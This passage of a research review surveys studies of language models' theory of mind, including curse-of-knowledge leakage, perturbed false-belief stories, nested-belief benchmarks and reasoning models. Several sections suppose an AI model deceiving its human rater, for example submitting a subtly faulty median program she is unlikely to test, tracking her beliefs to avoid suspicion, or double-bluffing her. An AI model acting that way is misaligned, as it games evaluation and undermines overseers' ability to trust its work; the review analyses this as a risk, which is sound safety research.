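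I think passing a well-controlled test shows that a model's answers depend on what a character has seen or been told, at least when the story states this explicitly and someone asks about it. Older models lacked this ability. Passing doesn't show how the model does it, or whether it would keep track of someone's beliefs when nobody asks.

### When the model's own knowledge leaks

People find it hard to ignore what they know when they judge what someone else believes, a bias psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom demonstrated it in adults in 2007. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated their experiment with language models in a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

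Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to one of three other containers and then rearranges all four. The test-taker estimates how likely Alice is to look first in each container, using percentages that add up to 100. Alice's belief is the same in every condition, but the test-taker learns the violin's new location only in some of them, so any difference between conditions must come from what the test-taker knows. Adults who knew the new location gave that container a probability 11 percentage points higher than adults who didn't, and the effect was larger when the container stood where the blue one had been.

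GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the blue container in every condition, so being told the violin's new location had no effect. GPT-4o-mini assigned it only 12–35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o did better when it was told the new location (about 77% on blue) than when it wasn't (43%), whereas people tend to do worse when they know it.

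Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 predicted that people would put 80–85% on the blue container, but they put between 59% and 71% on it. GPT-5 overestimated how well people reason about beliefs, even though its written reasoning often cited research findings, mostly from simpler experiments with two containers. An accurate model of a rater would have to include the beliefs she actually has, even unjustified ones.

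Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found a great deal of this kind of leakage by having models speak *as* a character, despite GPT-5's perfect score. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model's input contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks.

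Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact. Zhang counted how often replies used the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they used the fact from the other version, to correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them directly what the character could perceive. The difference was just as large in the foreign-language scenes where they had answered correctly.

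Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, staying at 9 points or below in the main conditions. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points with the language list, but only 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort. Leakage could also depend on the input format. It rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro when Zhang changed four features of the prompt together, and from 0 to 62 for the open-weight Gemma-4-31B when only the layout of the scene record changed.

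Zhang's explanation is that fiction often tells the reader things the characters don't know, so models have learned to continue a scene from the narrator's position. This is supported by the finding that open-weight models leaked almost as much when they wrote the line in the role of the scene's author. The narrator's view, which makes false-belief questions easy, may therefore make it hard for a model to speak for a character who knows less.

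A model writing for a rater is in a situation more like Zhang's than Yongsatianchot's, because nobody asks the model what the rater believes. Suppose the model knows that its program for finding the median fails on even-length lists. The rater has a 20% chance of testing one, and the faulty program is worth submitting only if that chance is below 30%. If the model's own knowledge raised its estimate by 11 points, as it did for the adults, the model would put the chance at 31% and write the correct program instead. This leakage would protect the rater from a model trying to exploit what she doesn't know.

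It would also make an honest model less useful to her. If the model assumed that she already knew about even-length lists, it might not warn her about them, and she would think that the program works. Leakage should therefore make deliberate misleading rarer and accidental misleading more common. Developers can't rely on leakage to reduce deliberate misleading, since most of the proprietary models Zhang tested leaked very little.

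## Why do small changes to a story make models fail?

A model that tracks what Sam has seen should still predict her belief correctly when the story is changed so that she sees more. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested this with Kosinski's popcorn story. In the original, Sam cannot see inside a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to the correct answer, that she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and should believe that the bag contains it. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

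A small change of this kind is called a *perturbation*. Some perturbations change the right answer, as the transparent plastic does, and others do not. Ullman made three more changes to the popcorn story and four to an unexpected-transfer story. In that story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes home.

| Change | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
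|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to say chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
| The cat moves from a glass chest to a transparent box | box | chest (94%) |
| The cat sits *on* the basket, then *on* the box | box | basket (97%) |
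| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | box | basket (97%) |
| The question is what Mark thinks | box | basket (99%) |

GPT-3.5 gave the answer that fits the unaltered story all eight times, even for Mark, who had moved the cat himself. But its answers also depended on irrelevant details. In the story where Sam is delighted with her transparent bag, Ullman asked what she loves eating, and the model favored popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of his paper had reported chocolate for this question as well, and he traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences.

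Natalie Shapira and colleagues followed with larger stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applying Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% right in these tests when the container was transparent, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for working out what kind of mistake this is.

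### Ten kinds of change

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested a wider range of changes. They wrote seven scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five taken from Ullman and five new. They then used a template to generate 1,088 questions, 16 for every story, including control questions about what was really in the container.

In one of the new kinds, a character forms a false belief without any misleading label. Esther shakes a gift box and can tell that it holds small pieces, perhaps chocolate truffles or licorice. She has told her parents that she likes truffles but not licorice, and they wrote on the card that she will like the present. She should conclude that the box holds truffles, but it holds licorice.

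The six models were old open models: Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Vicuna-33B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B and DBRX. Nickel and colleagues had them answer either immediately or after writing down what the character believed at each sentence of the story. The table gives their average accuracy on the false-belief questions.

| Kind of change | Immediate answer | With written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
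| Question about another character | 72% | 77% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% |
| Object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| Character reasons from past experience | 51% | 52% |
| Character filled or labeled the container | 46% | 50% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| Belief inferred from someone's attitude, as with Esther | 38% | 26% |
| Misleading information from a known trickster | 36% | 61% |
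| Character cannot understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 33% | 24% |

Adding irrelevant details didn't lower the models' accuracy on average, so they don't fail just because a story looks unfamiliar. They did worst when the change affected what the character could see or understand. Llama-3-70B answered every unaltered question correctly, but its accuracy fell to 43% when the containers were transparent and 20% when "in" was changed to "on".

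These figures for single models are rough because they seem to come from only about 8 to 14 answers each (43% is 6 out of 14, and 20% is 2 out of 10), so one more right answer could raise a score by 7 percentage points or more. The averages are more reliable, but they come from variations on just seven scenarios, and Nickel and colleagues did not test people on them.

Writing out their reasoning helped models most on the trickster and unaltered stories, but hurt on four of the ten kinds of altered story. Nickel and colleagues suggest that when the decisive detail comes early, such as that the character cannot read, it loses influence as the model writes more steps. Models' final answers still tended to be right when their written steps were right, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. Wrong answers therefore often came with an earlier mistake about the character's belief, which better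 reasoning might prevent.

### Reasoning models and objects in plain view

Nickel and colleagues left out models trained to reason because they could not control the form of the reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that such models do much better. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. All got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories.

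Newer models may have trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on the same principles. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box full of toys, with "nike shoes" on the label. The researchers asked two questions about each kind of change and scored each answer out of two points, depending on whether the answer and its reasoning were right. The table gives the share of points each model earned.

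| Kind of change | GPT-5 | Claude | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a wrong label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Character cannot read | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Character wrote the wrong label | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Character hears about the move by phone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
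| Object moves between transparent containers | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Object moves from the top of one thing to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the stories in the last two rows, Lin moves a flower while Adu is away. In one, Adu puts the flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu puts it on top of a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In both stories the flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, so de Haan and colleagues count the aquarium and the suitcase as the right answers. Claude's reasoning about the suitcase story described the events correctly, including that Adu had missed the move, but it identified the story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that he would look on the chest.

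The pattern is striking, but there were only 14 questions, and the last two rows each come from two questions about a single story. The intended answers are also open to dispute. The new version leaves out a sentence from Ullman's "on" story in which John looks around the room, and it ends by stating that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. One could reasonably answer that Adu walks in expecting the flower to be on the chest and corrects himself a second later. De Haan and colleagues report no answers from people, so it isn't clear how many would say "suitcase".

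The missing sentence may not be the whole explanation, though. In Ullman's transparent-container story, GPT-3.5 kept making the mistake even when John looked carefully around the room. It would be easy to test whether current models do the same, and someone should do that before concluding much from these zeros.

### A familiar story

The models may fail because they have learned how such stories usually go, as Pang and colleagues suspected. For example, when one character moves an object while another is out, the absent character usually looks in the old place. This would explain why GPT-3.5's errors so consistently matched the unaltered stories.

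A model that applied this pattern too readily would do well on false-belief stories and badly on true-belief ones. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues that fit this prediction. On a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories, the reasoning model o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones.

The smaller model o3-mini shifted in the same direction when it reasoned longer. Its false-belief score rose from 62.5% at the lowest effort setting to 99.5% at the highest, while its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The two scores averaged 64% at both settings, so the extra reasoning made it attribute false beliefs more often without making it better at telling when a character had one.

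This isn't true of reasoning models in general. o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning effort. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had the opposite bias, scoring 38.5% on false-belief stories and 80.5% on true-belief ones. Still, the result shows that a near-perfect false-belief score can be misleading unless the model is also tested on matching true-belief stories.

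### A missed inference

The models might also fail because they don't work out what a character can see. A model that didn't realize the character can see into a transparent bag would treat the altered story as an ordinary false-belief story and answer "chocolate". A model following the familiar pattern would give the same answer, so we can't tell from the wrong answer alone why a model failed.

Pi and colleagues designed the SCALPEL method to find the step at which a model goes wrong. They add the missing inferences to the text and see which ones help. In one of their 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model must then say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version of each scenario 20 times.

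GPT-4 got 20% right with the basic transparent container. Calling the container "see-through" or adding that anyone could see inside it made no difference. The score rose to 40% when Anna read the label and then looked at the container, and to 90% when she also recognized what was inside. GPT-3.5 went from 22% to 54% with the same addition.

Any extra sentence puts more distance between the label and the question, and that alone might have weakened the label's influence. So Pi and colleagues also tried a version in which Anna recognizes what the label says, and GPT-4 got only 27% right. In another version, she visualizes what is inside. This wording mentions a mental state without establishing that she knows the contents, and GPT-4 got 56% right.

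Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what it contains. They also think GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the sentences they added did not make the stories more similar to published ones.

The first conclusion is fairly convincing, but the second is less so. If the text states that Anna recognizes the ice cream, GPT-4 has little left to work out about her belief. The rise to 56% with "visualizes" also suggests that some of the improvement came just from drawing attention to the contents. The experiment identifies a step that GPT-4 missed, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 reasoned about beliefs once the text supplied that step.

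For the newer models, de Haan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. People can picture the flower on top of the suitcase and immediately see that Adu would notice it, while a model has to derive this from the words. But the reasoning models did well with Jake's see-through shoe box, so they can make use of a container's transparency. Unlike the flower stories, the shoe-box story states explicitly that you can see what is inside. The flower stories also follow the Sally-Anne pattern much more closely, since one character leaves and another moves an object.

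Both explanations therefore remain possible. Researchers could use Pi and colleagues' method to help distinguish them, by adding to the suitcase story that Adu sees the flower as he enters. If the models then answered "suitcase", they had probably failed to infer this before. If they still answered "chest", they would be following the familiar pattern even when the story contradicts it.

### An unsteady search

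De Haan and colleagues have another explanation for why reasoning models do better. They think the models could mostly solve these problems already, but an odd prompt could easily make them fail, and training to reason made them more likely to find the right answer. Outside the two plain-view stories, Claude got all the points with reasoning on and 70% of them with reasoning off.

In one case, Jake puts toys in a box, writes "nike shoes" on it himself and then reads the label. Claude without reasoning answered that he believes the box contains shoes, saying the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and correctly said that Jake knows what he packed. Claude could evidently make the inference once it considered it, though the follow-up question may have hinted that something was wrong. The extra space in Ullman's prompt is another sign of instability.

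An unsteady search should produce scattered errors, with a model getting a story wrong in one run or wording and right in another. This explanation fits most of the lost points in de Haan and colleagues' results, but not those on the plain-view stories. On those stories, four of the five model versions scored zero on all four questions, and GPT-5 earned only half the points on two of them. If the questions are fair, it is more plausible that the models followed a familiar pattern or missed an inference.

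### Is there one model of minds behind the answers?

All these tests change a story and check one answer. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested instead whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. They define a theory of mind as a single causal model of how beliefs, desires and costs lead to actions, which someone who has it should be able to apply in very different situations.

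Muchovej and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on a story in which Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief, possibly wrong, about what is in each, and he likes at least one of the fruits. If he is rational, he opens the box unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. They recorded how likely GPT-4o thought each choice was for all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires. Its predictions agreed best with a model that took into account Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking to the basket. They agreed less well with simpler models, including one in which Jason always opens the box, which is right 85% of the time.

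The second setting has the same structure as the first but a different story. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90 minutes, and each is action, romance or a mixture. GPT-4o's predictions still fitted the full model best, but less closely than in the first setting. Its predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, although a reasoner using one causal model should have made matching choices.

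The settings aren't fully equivalent, however. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a mixed film, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. This affects 2 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. A perfectly consistent reasoner would choose the basket in 4 combinations. If it also waited in those two cases, it would choose the later film in 6, and the correlation between its choices would be about 0.78 instead of 1. GPT-4o's correlation was still well below that, so the mismatch probably explains only part of the result.

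Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the task and had GPT-4o infer what the character believed or wanted from what he did. Its inferences about beliefs correlated well between the settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18). Even within a setting, its predictions of actions were often inconsistent with its inferences about mental states, which is evidence against it having a separate working model for each setting. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

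The version of GPT-4o tested dates from May 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for current models. The test also demands more than a model would need to mislead a rater. A model that could predict how people check programs, but failed on questions about fruit and films, would know enough to exploit the rater who tests only lists of three numbers.

### Does a failure show that the ability is missing?

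Ullman thinks a few failures should count for more than many successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but fails on 213 × 261. It scores above 99%, but it has probably memorized the small products, because a general method would work for larger numbers too. A model that solves twenty Sally-Anne stories and fails when the basket becomes transparent would likewise have learned something narrower than theory of mind.

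The argument works against a claim that the model has a fully general ability, but it doesn't show that the model has no ability at all. Most adults would also get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to answer immediately, even though they know how to multiply. Psychologists call the underlying ability *competence* and what someone manages on a particular occasion *performance*. Bad performance can come from a lack of competence or from other demands of the task.

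Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, apply this distinction to perturbed stories. A story with a transparent bag requires the model to understand transparency and combine it with the rest of the story. If it fails at that, researchers should hesitate to conclude that it has no theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues ran a control study with Ullman's kinds of change, and Hu and colleagues report that people also did worse on the altered stories, though considerably better than the models. Researchers therefore can't assume that every person would pass.

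Putting a scene into words adds another difficulty. A child watching a puppet show just sees the bag, but a reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason, so a label in the text seems important even if the character has no use for it. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labeled as video, and an engineer's boss tells her what is on it and that she should ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them pay too much attention to such hints.

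The length or complexity of a story can't easily explain every failure. Replacing "in" with "on" adds almost nothing to read or remember, yet that change alone can make a model fail. Some of the extra demands are also arguably part of theory of mind, since working out what someone can see is usually the first step in working out what they believe.

Later successes are also ambiguous, because developers can train a model on the stories it failed, which Hu and colleagues call *training away* the test. They compare this to adding an entry to a multiplication table after every mistake, which produces more right answers without any ability to multiply. They recommend testing open models that developers cannot quietly update, adding controls for the other demands of the task and comparing models with people. Training on Ullman's stories could have helped the reasoning models with de Haan and colleagues'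 new stories, which are quite similar. But Ullman's paper also contains the two plain-view changes, so the training would have had to help with the other changes and not with those two.

A model that tracks beliefs only in some situations can still exploit a rater's beliefs in those situations, so its best results are the better guide to whether it could mislead her this way. Its worst results matter more to a developer who needs it to understand users in every situation. A rater's beliefs about a program come mainly from what she has read, tried herself or heard from others. Apart from the two plain-view stories, the reasoning models answered most questions about beliefs of this kind correctly, so their failures on the stories about flowers and suitcases give her little protection.

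## How many layers of belief can models follow?

Most of the stories so far tested whether models can follow first-order beliefs, such as what Sam thinks is in the bag. A model only needs to follow a first-order belief to mislead the rater in the median example, who thinks three numbers are enough.

To avoid suspicion, a model has to represent a second-order belief, namely what the rater believes about the model's own beliefs. Suppose the rater later tries 1, 2, 3, 4 and finds the fault. If she thinks the model believed its program was correct, she will probably treat the fault as an honest mistake. If she thinks the model knew about the fault, she will check its other answers more carefully.

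A double bluff requires third-order reasoning. If a rater distrusts the model so much that she rejects whatever it recommends, the model could recommend the correct one of two programs, expecting her to approve the faulty one. It would be relying on her belief that it wants her to believe something false, which has three layers if "wants" counts as a layer, like "believes".

These orders apply only to misleading that targets a rater's beliefs. A model that has learned that a rater does the opposite of what it recommends can double-bluff her without representing why she does so.

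In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a collection of deceptive dialogue from the board game Avalon. They write that a deceiver generally reasons one order above its target. To catch the deceiver, the target has to model how the deceiver models the target, and the deceiver can then go one order higher. But the paper also cites behavioral models in which people mostly reason at first or second order. If those models are right, a deceiver would rarely need more than third-order beliefs.

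### A nested story, step by step

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test of nested beliefs, usually called HiToM. Each story has five characters and five questions, which range from where an object really is (zeroth order) to a belief nested four levels deep (fourth order).

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints a HiToM story in which five people enter a bathroom where a green pepper is in a suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves it to a pantry and leaves, and then Lucas leaves. Alexander moves it back to the suitcase and leaves last. Under HiToM's instructions, people see everything in the room until they leave. The table shows where each of them thinks the pepper is.

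| Event | Sophia | Jacob | Lily | Lucas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five enter | suitcase | suitcase | suitcase | suitcase | suitcase |
| Sophia moves the pepper | bottle | bottle | bottle | bottle | bottle |
| Sophia and Jacob leave | bottle | bottle | bottle | bottle | bottle |
| Lily moves the pepper | bottle | bottle | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Lily and Lucas leave | bottle | bottle | pantry | pantry | pantry |
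| Alexander moves the pepper | bottle | bottle | pantry | pantry | suitcase |

Second-order beliefs also depend on who saw whom watching. Alexander saw Lucas watch Lily's move and then leave, so Alexander thinks that Lucas thinks the pepper is in the pantry. Lucas missed the last move, so he wrongly thinks that Alexander thinks it is in the pantry too. At third order, Alexander thinks that Lucas thinks that Sophia thinks it is in the bottle, because both men saw her leave while it was there. At fourth order, Alexander thinks that Lucas thinks that Lily thinks that Sophia thinks it is in the bottle, for the same reason.

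However, a fourth-order question about this story can be answered from just one first-order belief. The people named in a question were all in the room together until the first of them left, so the answer is always where the pepper was at that moment, which is where the first person to leave believes it is.

Lies can break this shortcut, and half of HiToM's stories include them. Suppose Lucas privately tells Jacob afterwards that the pepper is in a drawer. Under HiToM's rules, people tend to trust someone who left the room later than they did, so Jacob now thinks it is in the drawer. Lucas still thinks it is in the pantry but thinks Jacob thinks it is in the drawer. Alexander didn't hear the lie, so he thinks Jacob still thinks it is in the bottle.

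GPT-4 got about 60% of HiToM's questions right in 2023, and it did worse on stories with lies. It often seemed to answer a simpler question than the one asked. Its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answers 60% of the time, although the correct answers to the two orders of question matched only 22% of the time.

### GPT-4 and adults on the same statements

GPT-4 looked much better in Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words and 20 true-or-false statements about each. Half of the statements were about nested mental states, and the other half were about facts in the story, which checked that the reader had followed it. They tested five models, all now several generations old, and 29,259 people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement.

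Street and colleagues count the respondent's own mind, so their orders run from two to six instead of one to five. But a recount in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that statements at the top two levels contain only three or four nested mental states, because some of their mental-state verbs are joined side by side rather than nested.

| Published order | Nested states | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
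|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 3–4 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 3–4 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Flan-PaLM is a Google model. The other three models scored between 50% and 59% overall, where guessing would give 50%.

Street and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4 beat people at the highest order, but by their own test the difference was not statistically significant. The "people" column also gives the accuracy of majority answers rather than that of a typical person. The researchers counted a statement as correct if most of the about 50 people who judged it in each condition were right. If each person had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would almost always be right. The typical adult may therefore have done worse than 90%, which would make GPT-4's result more impressive.

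The scores don't fall steadily with order, either. People did better at published order five than at four, and Street and colleagues suggest that a different cognitive process may take over at five. A simpler possibility is that, with only 14 statements at each order, the ones at five happened to be easier.

The preprint's conclusion was that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM." The version in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* (2026) no longer has this claim in its abstract, and its discussion includes a warning that the results may not carry over to dialogue.

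### Deep questions with shallow answers

You et al. wanted to measure how much nested reasoning such questions really require. They go through the chain of people in a question one name at a time, find the event that settles the answer at each step, and count the distinct events. They call this count the *effective order*.

If the question is where Alexander thinks Lucas thinks Lily thinks Sophia thinks the pepper is, the effective order is three, because the answers at the four steps depend on three different events. Alexander's move determines where he thinks the pepper is. Lily's move determines where he thinks Lucas thinks it is, and also where he thinks Lucas thinks Lily thinks it is. Sophia's move determines the answer to the full question. If the question is instead where Sophia thinks Jacob thinks Lily thinks Lucas thinks the pepper is, the effective order is one, because Sophia's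 move determines the answer at every step.

Only 3 of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or is the object's real location. Street and colleagues' statements also have a low average effective order, at 2.0 even for the highest level. This figure is less certain because You and colleagues used a language model to help annotate the stories. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested mental states, the nested mental state appears explicitly in the story.

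GPT-4's near-human score therefore doesn't show that it could keep four perspectives apart. The people in the study were given the same statements, so their scores don't show that they could either.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models handled most altered first-order stories well, so one might expect them to do better on nested beliefs too. Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly, using HiToM, ToMBench and ToMATO, a test based on conversations between role-playing models. The reasoning models did better than their counterparts on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. The results on HiToM were mixed:

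| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 61% | o4-mini: 55%, o3: 75% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 69% | R1: 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 68% |

The gap was largest at fourth order, where DeepSeek-V3 got 61% right and R1 only 20%. More reasoning also seemed to hurt o3, whose HiToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. Removing the multiple-choice options raised R1's score from 55% to 69%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 56% to 51% when it answered without reasoning. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions about minds, and that reasoning models look for support for the listed options instead of working out the answer.

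A more mundane explanation for part of this is the limit on output length. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, wherever they could set a limit. English text has roughly four characters per token, so the limit is around 8,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which suggests that many of these responses were cut off before R1 reached an answer.

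A cutoff would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Removing the options could similarly help, because a model with no options to check may finish sooner. If the limit included o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would also have left less room for its answer.

Cut-off answers can't fully explain the drop. Gong and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found real mistakes, such as updating someone's belief after he had left the room. Repeating the experiment with a much higher length limit would show how much of the drop remains.

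HiToM's answer key is another problem. You and colleagues found that the test contains every question twice, with different instructions, and that the two copies have different "right" answers for 138 of its 600 questions. None of these are zeroth- or first-order questions, but 55 are among the 120 fourth-order questions. A model that always gave both copies the same answer could score at most 77% at fourth order and 88.5% overall. Gong and colleagues' scores fit 240 questions per order, so they probably used both copies. If so, o3's 83.8% was close to the maximum.

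### Newer models on harder questions

You et al. also wrote a new test, HopToM, in which a different event settles each step of the main questions. It has 100 scenarios, each written as both a story and a dialogue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows are averages over the same four models as the third row, and the step-by-step row covers only the stories.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
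|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, immediate answer | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, immediate answer | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Average of four models, immediate answer | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average when told to work step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Average with built-in reasoning | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |

Even the newest models did badly on fourth-order questions when they had to answer immediately. With built-in reasoning, they got about three times as many right, so long reasoning doesn't generally hurt performance at high orders. This makes the output limit a more plausible explanation for Gong and colleagues' results.

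People struggled as well, answering 33% correctly overall and about 9% at the two highest orders. But this was a small pilot with three stories, and the participants couldn't reread them, while the models had the full text.

### Nesting or losing track of events?

A model could fail a fourth-order question because it loses track of what happened, or because it can't combine the perspectives. Losing track seems to matter, since GPT-4 did worse on HiToM's longer stories and better when the answer was the first or last container mentioned.

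In two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, You and colleagues found strong evidence of trouble with nested beliefs. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. The researchers then blocked the models from using particular paragraphs of the story to see which ones an answer depended on. When a model was right, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When it answered a shorter question instead, blocking the paragraph that settled that question usually had the largest effect. In those cases, the models were using the story but relied on evidence about the wrong person's perspective.

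You and colleagues also split the task in two. The models recorded who saw each event and who knew that those people had seen it, and an ordinary program used these records to answer the nested questions. The average score on the stories was 70% at fourth order and 81% at fifth, compared with 39% and 35% when the models worked step by step. On a subset of 90 questions, the program got 73% right with the models' records and 100% with correct records. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in looking up the right perspective, but the models also made mistakes in their records. Some of those mistakes may involve nesting, because the records include who knew what others had seen.

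GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program when they themselves applied its rules to the records. They seem able to follow nested perspectives when they have an explicit procedure, but they often fail without one.

*OmniToM* (2026) suggests that much of the difficulty already appears with first-order beliefs, before any nesting. It scores models on how completely and accurately they list the facts and beliefs in a text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 out of 100 for facts, 53 for first-order beliefs and 55 for higher-order ones. The other models also did much worse on beliefs than on facts, but not consistently worse on nested beliefs than on first-order ones.

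A model can mislead a rater who reads an answer once and scores it by tracking only what she believes, which is a first-order belief. To avoid suspicion, it must also track what she thinks it believes, which is a second-order belief. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol got 92% of HopToM's first-order questions right but only 62% of its second-order questions. But HopToM's questions involve several people who saw different events, whereas a model and its rater have the same conversation in front of them, so working out what she thinks the model believes should usually be easier. The model would still have to plan what to write to make her think it.

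## Where does the ability come from, and how do models carry it internally?

Language models aren't taught about minds directly, but the text they learn to predict is full of people who know, suspect and misunderstand things. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families to find out how much belief reasoning a model can learn from such text. Developers publish the size of open-weight models and often what went into training them, so researchers can check which of these factors affect belief reasoning.

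### What text alone can teach

The test used 12 unexpected-transfer stories. In one, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket while John is either present or away. The story ends mid-sentence, with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to "box" and "basket" and computed log *p*(box) − log *p*(basket). A positive result means the model gave "box" the higher probability, which is correct only if John was away during the move. Each story had 16 versions, which also varied the place mentioned first and the place mentioned last, so a model couldn't pass by always naming the most recent one.

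The answers of 14 of the 41 models differed significantly depending on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models got 74.5% right and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people in the comparison, who each read one story, got about 82.7% right.

Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) made a significant difference. The base version of OLMo 2 13B, which had no instruction tuning, was one of the best performers. Models can therefore have some sensitivity to beliefs before anyone rates their answers, and feedback training could build on it.

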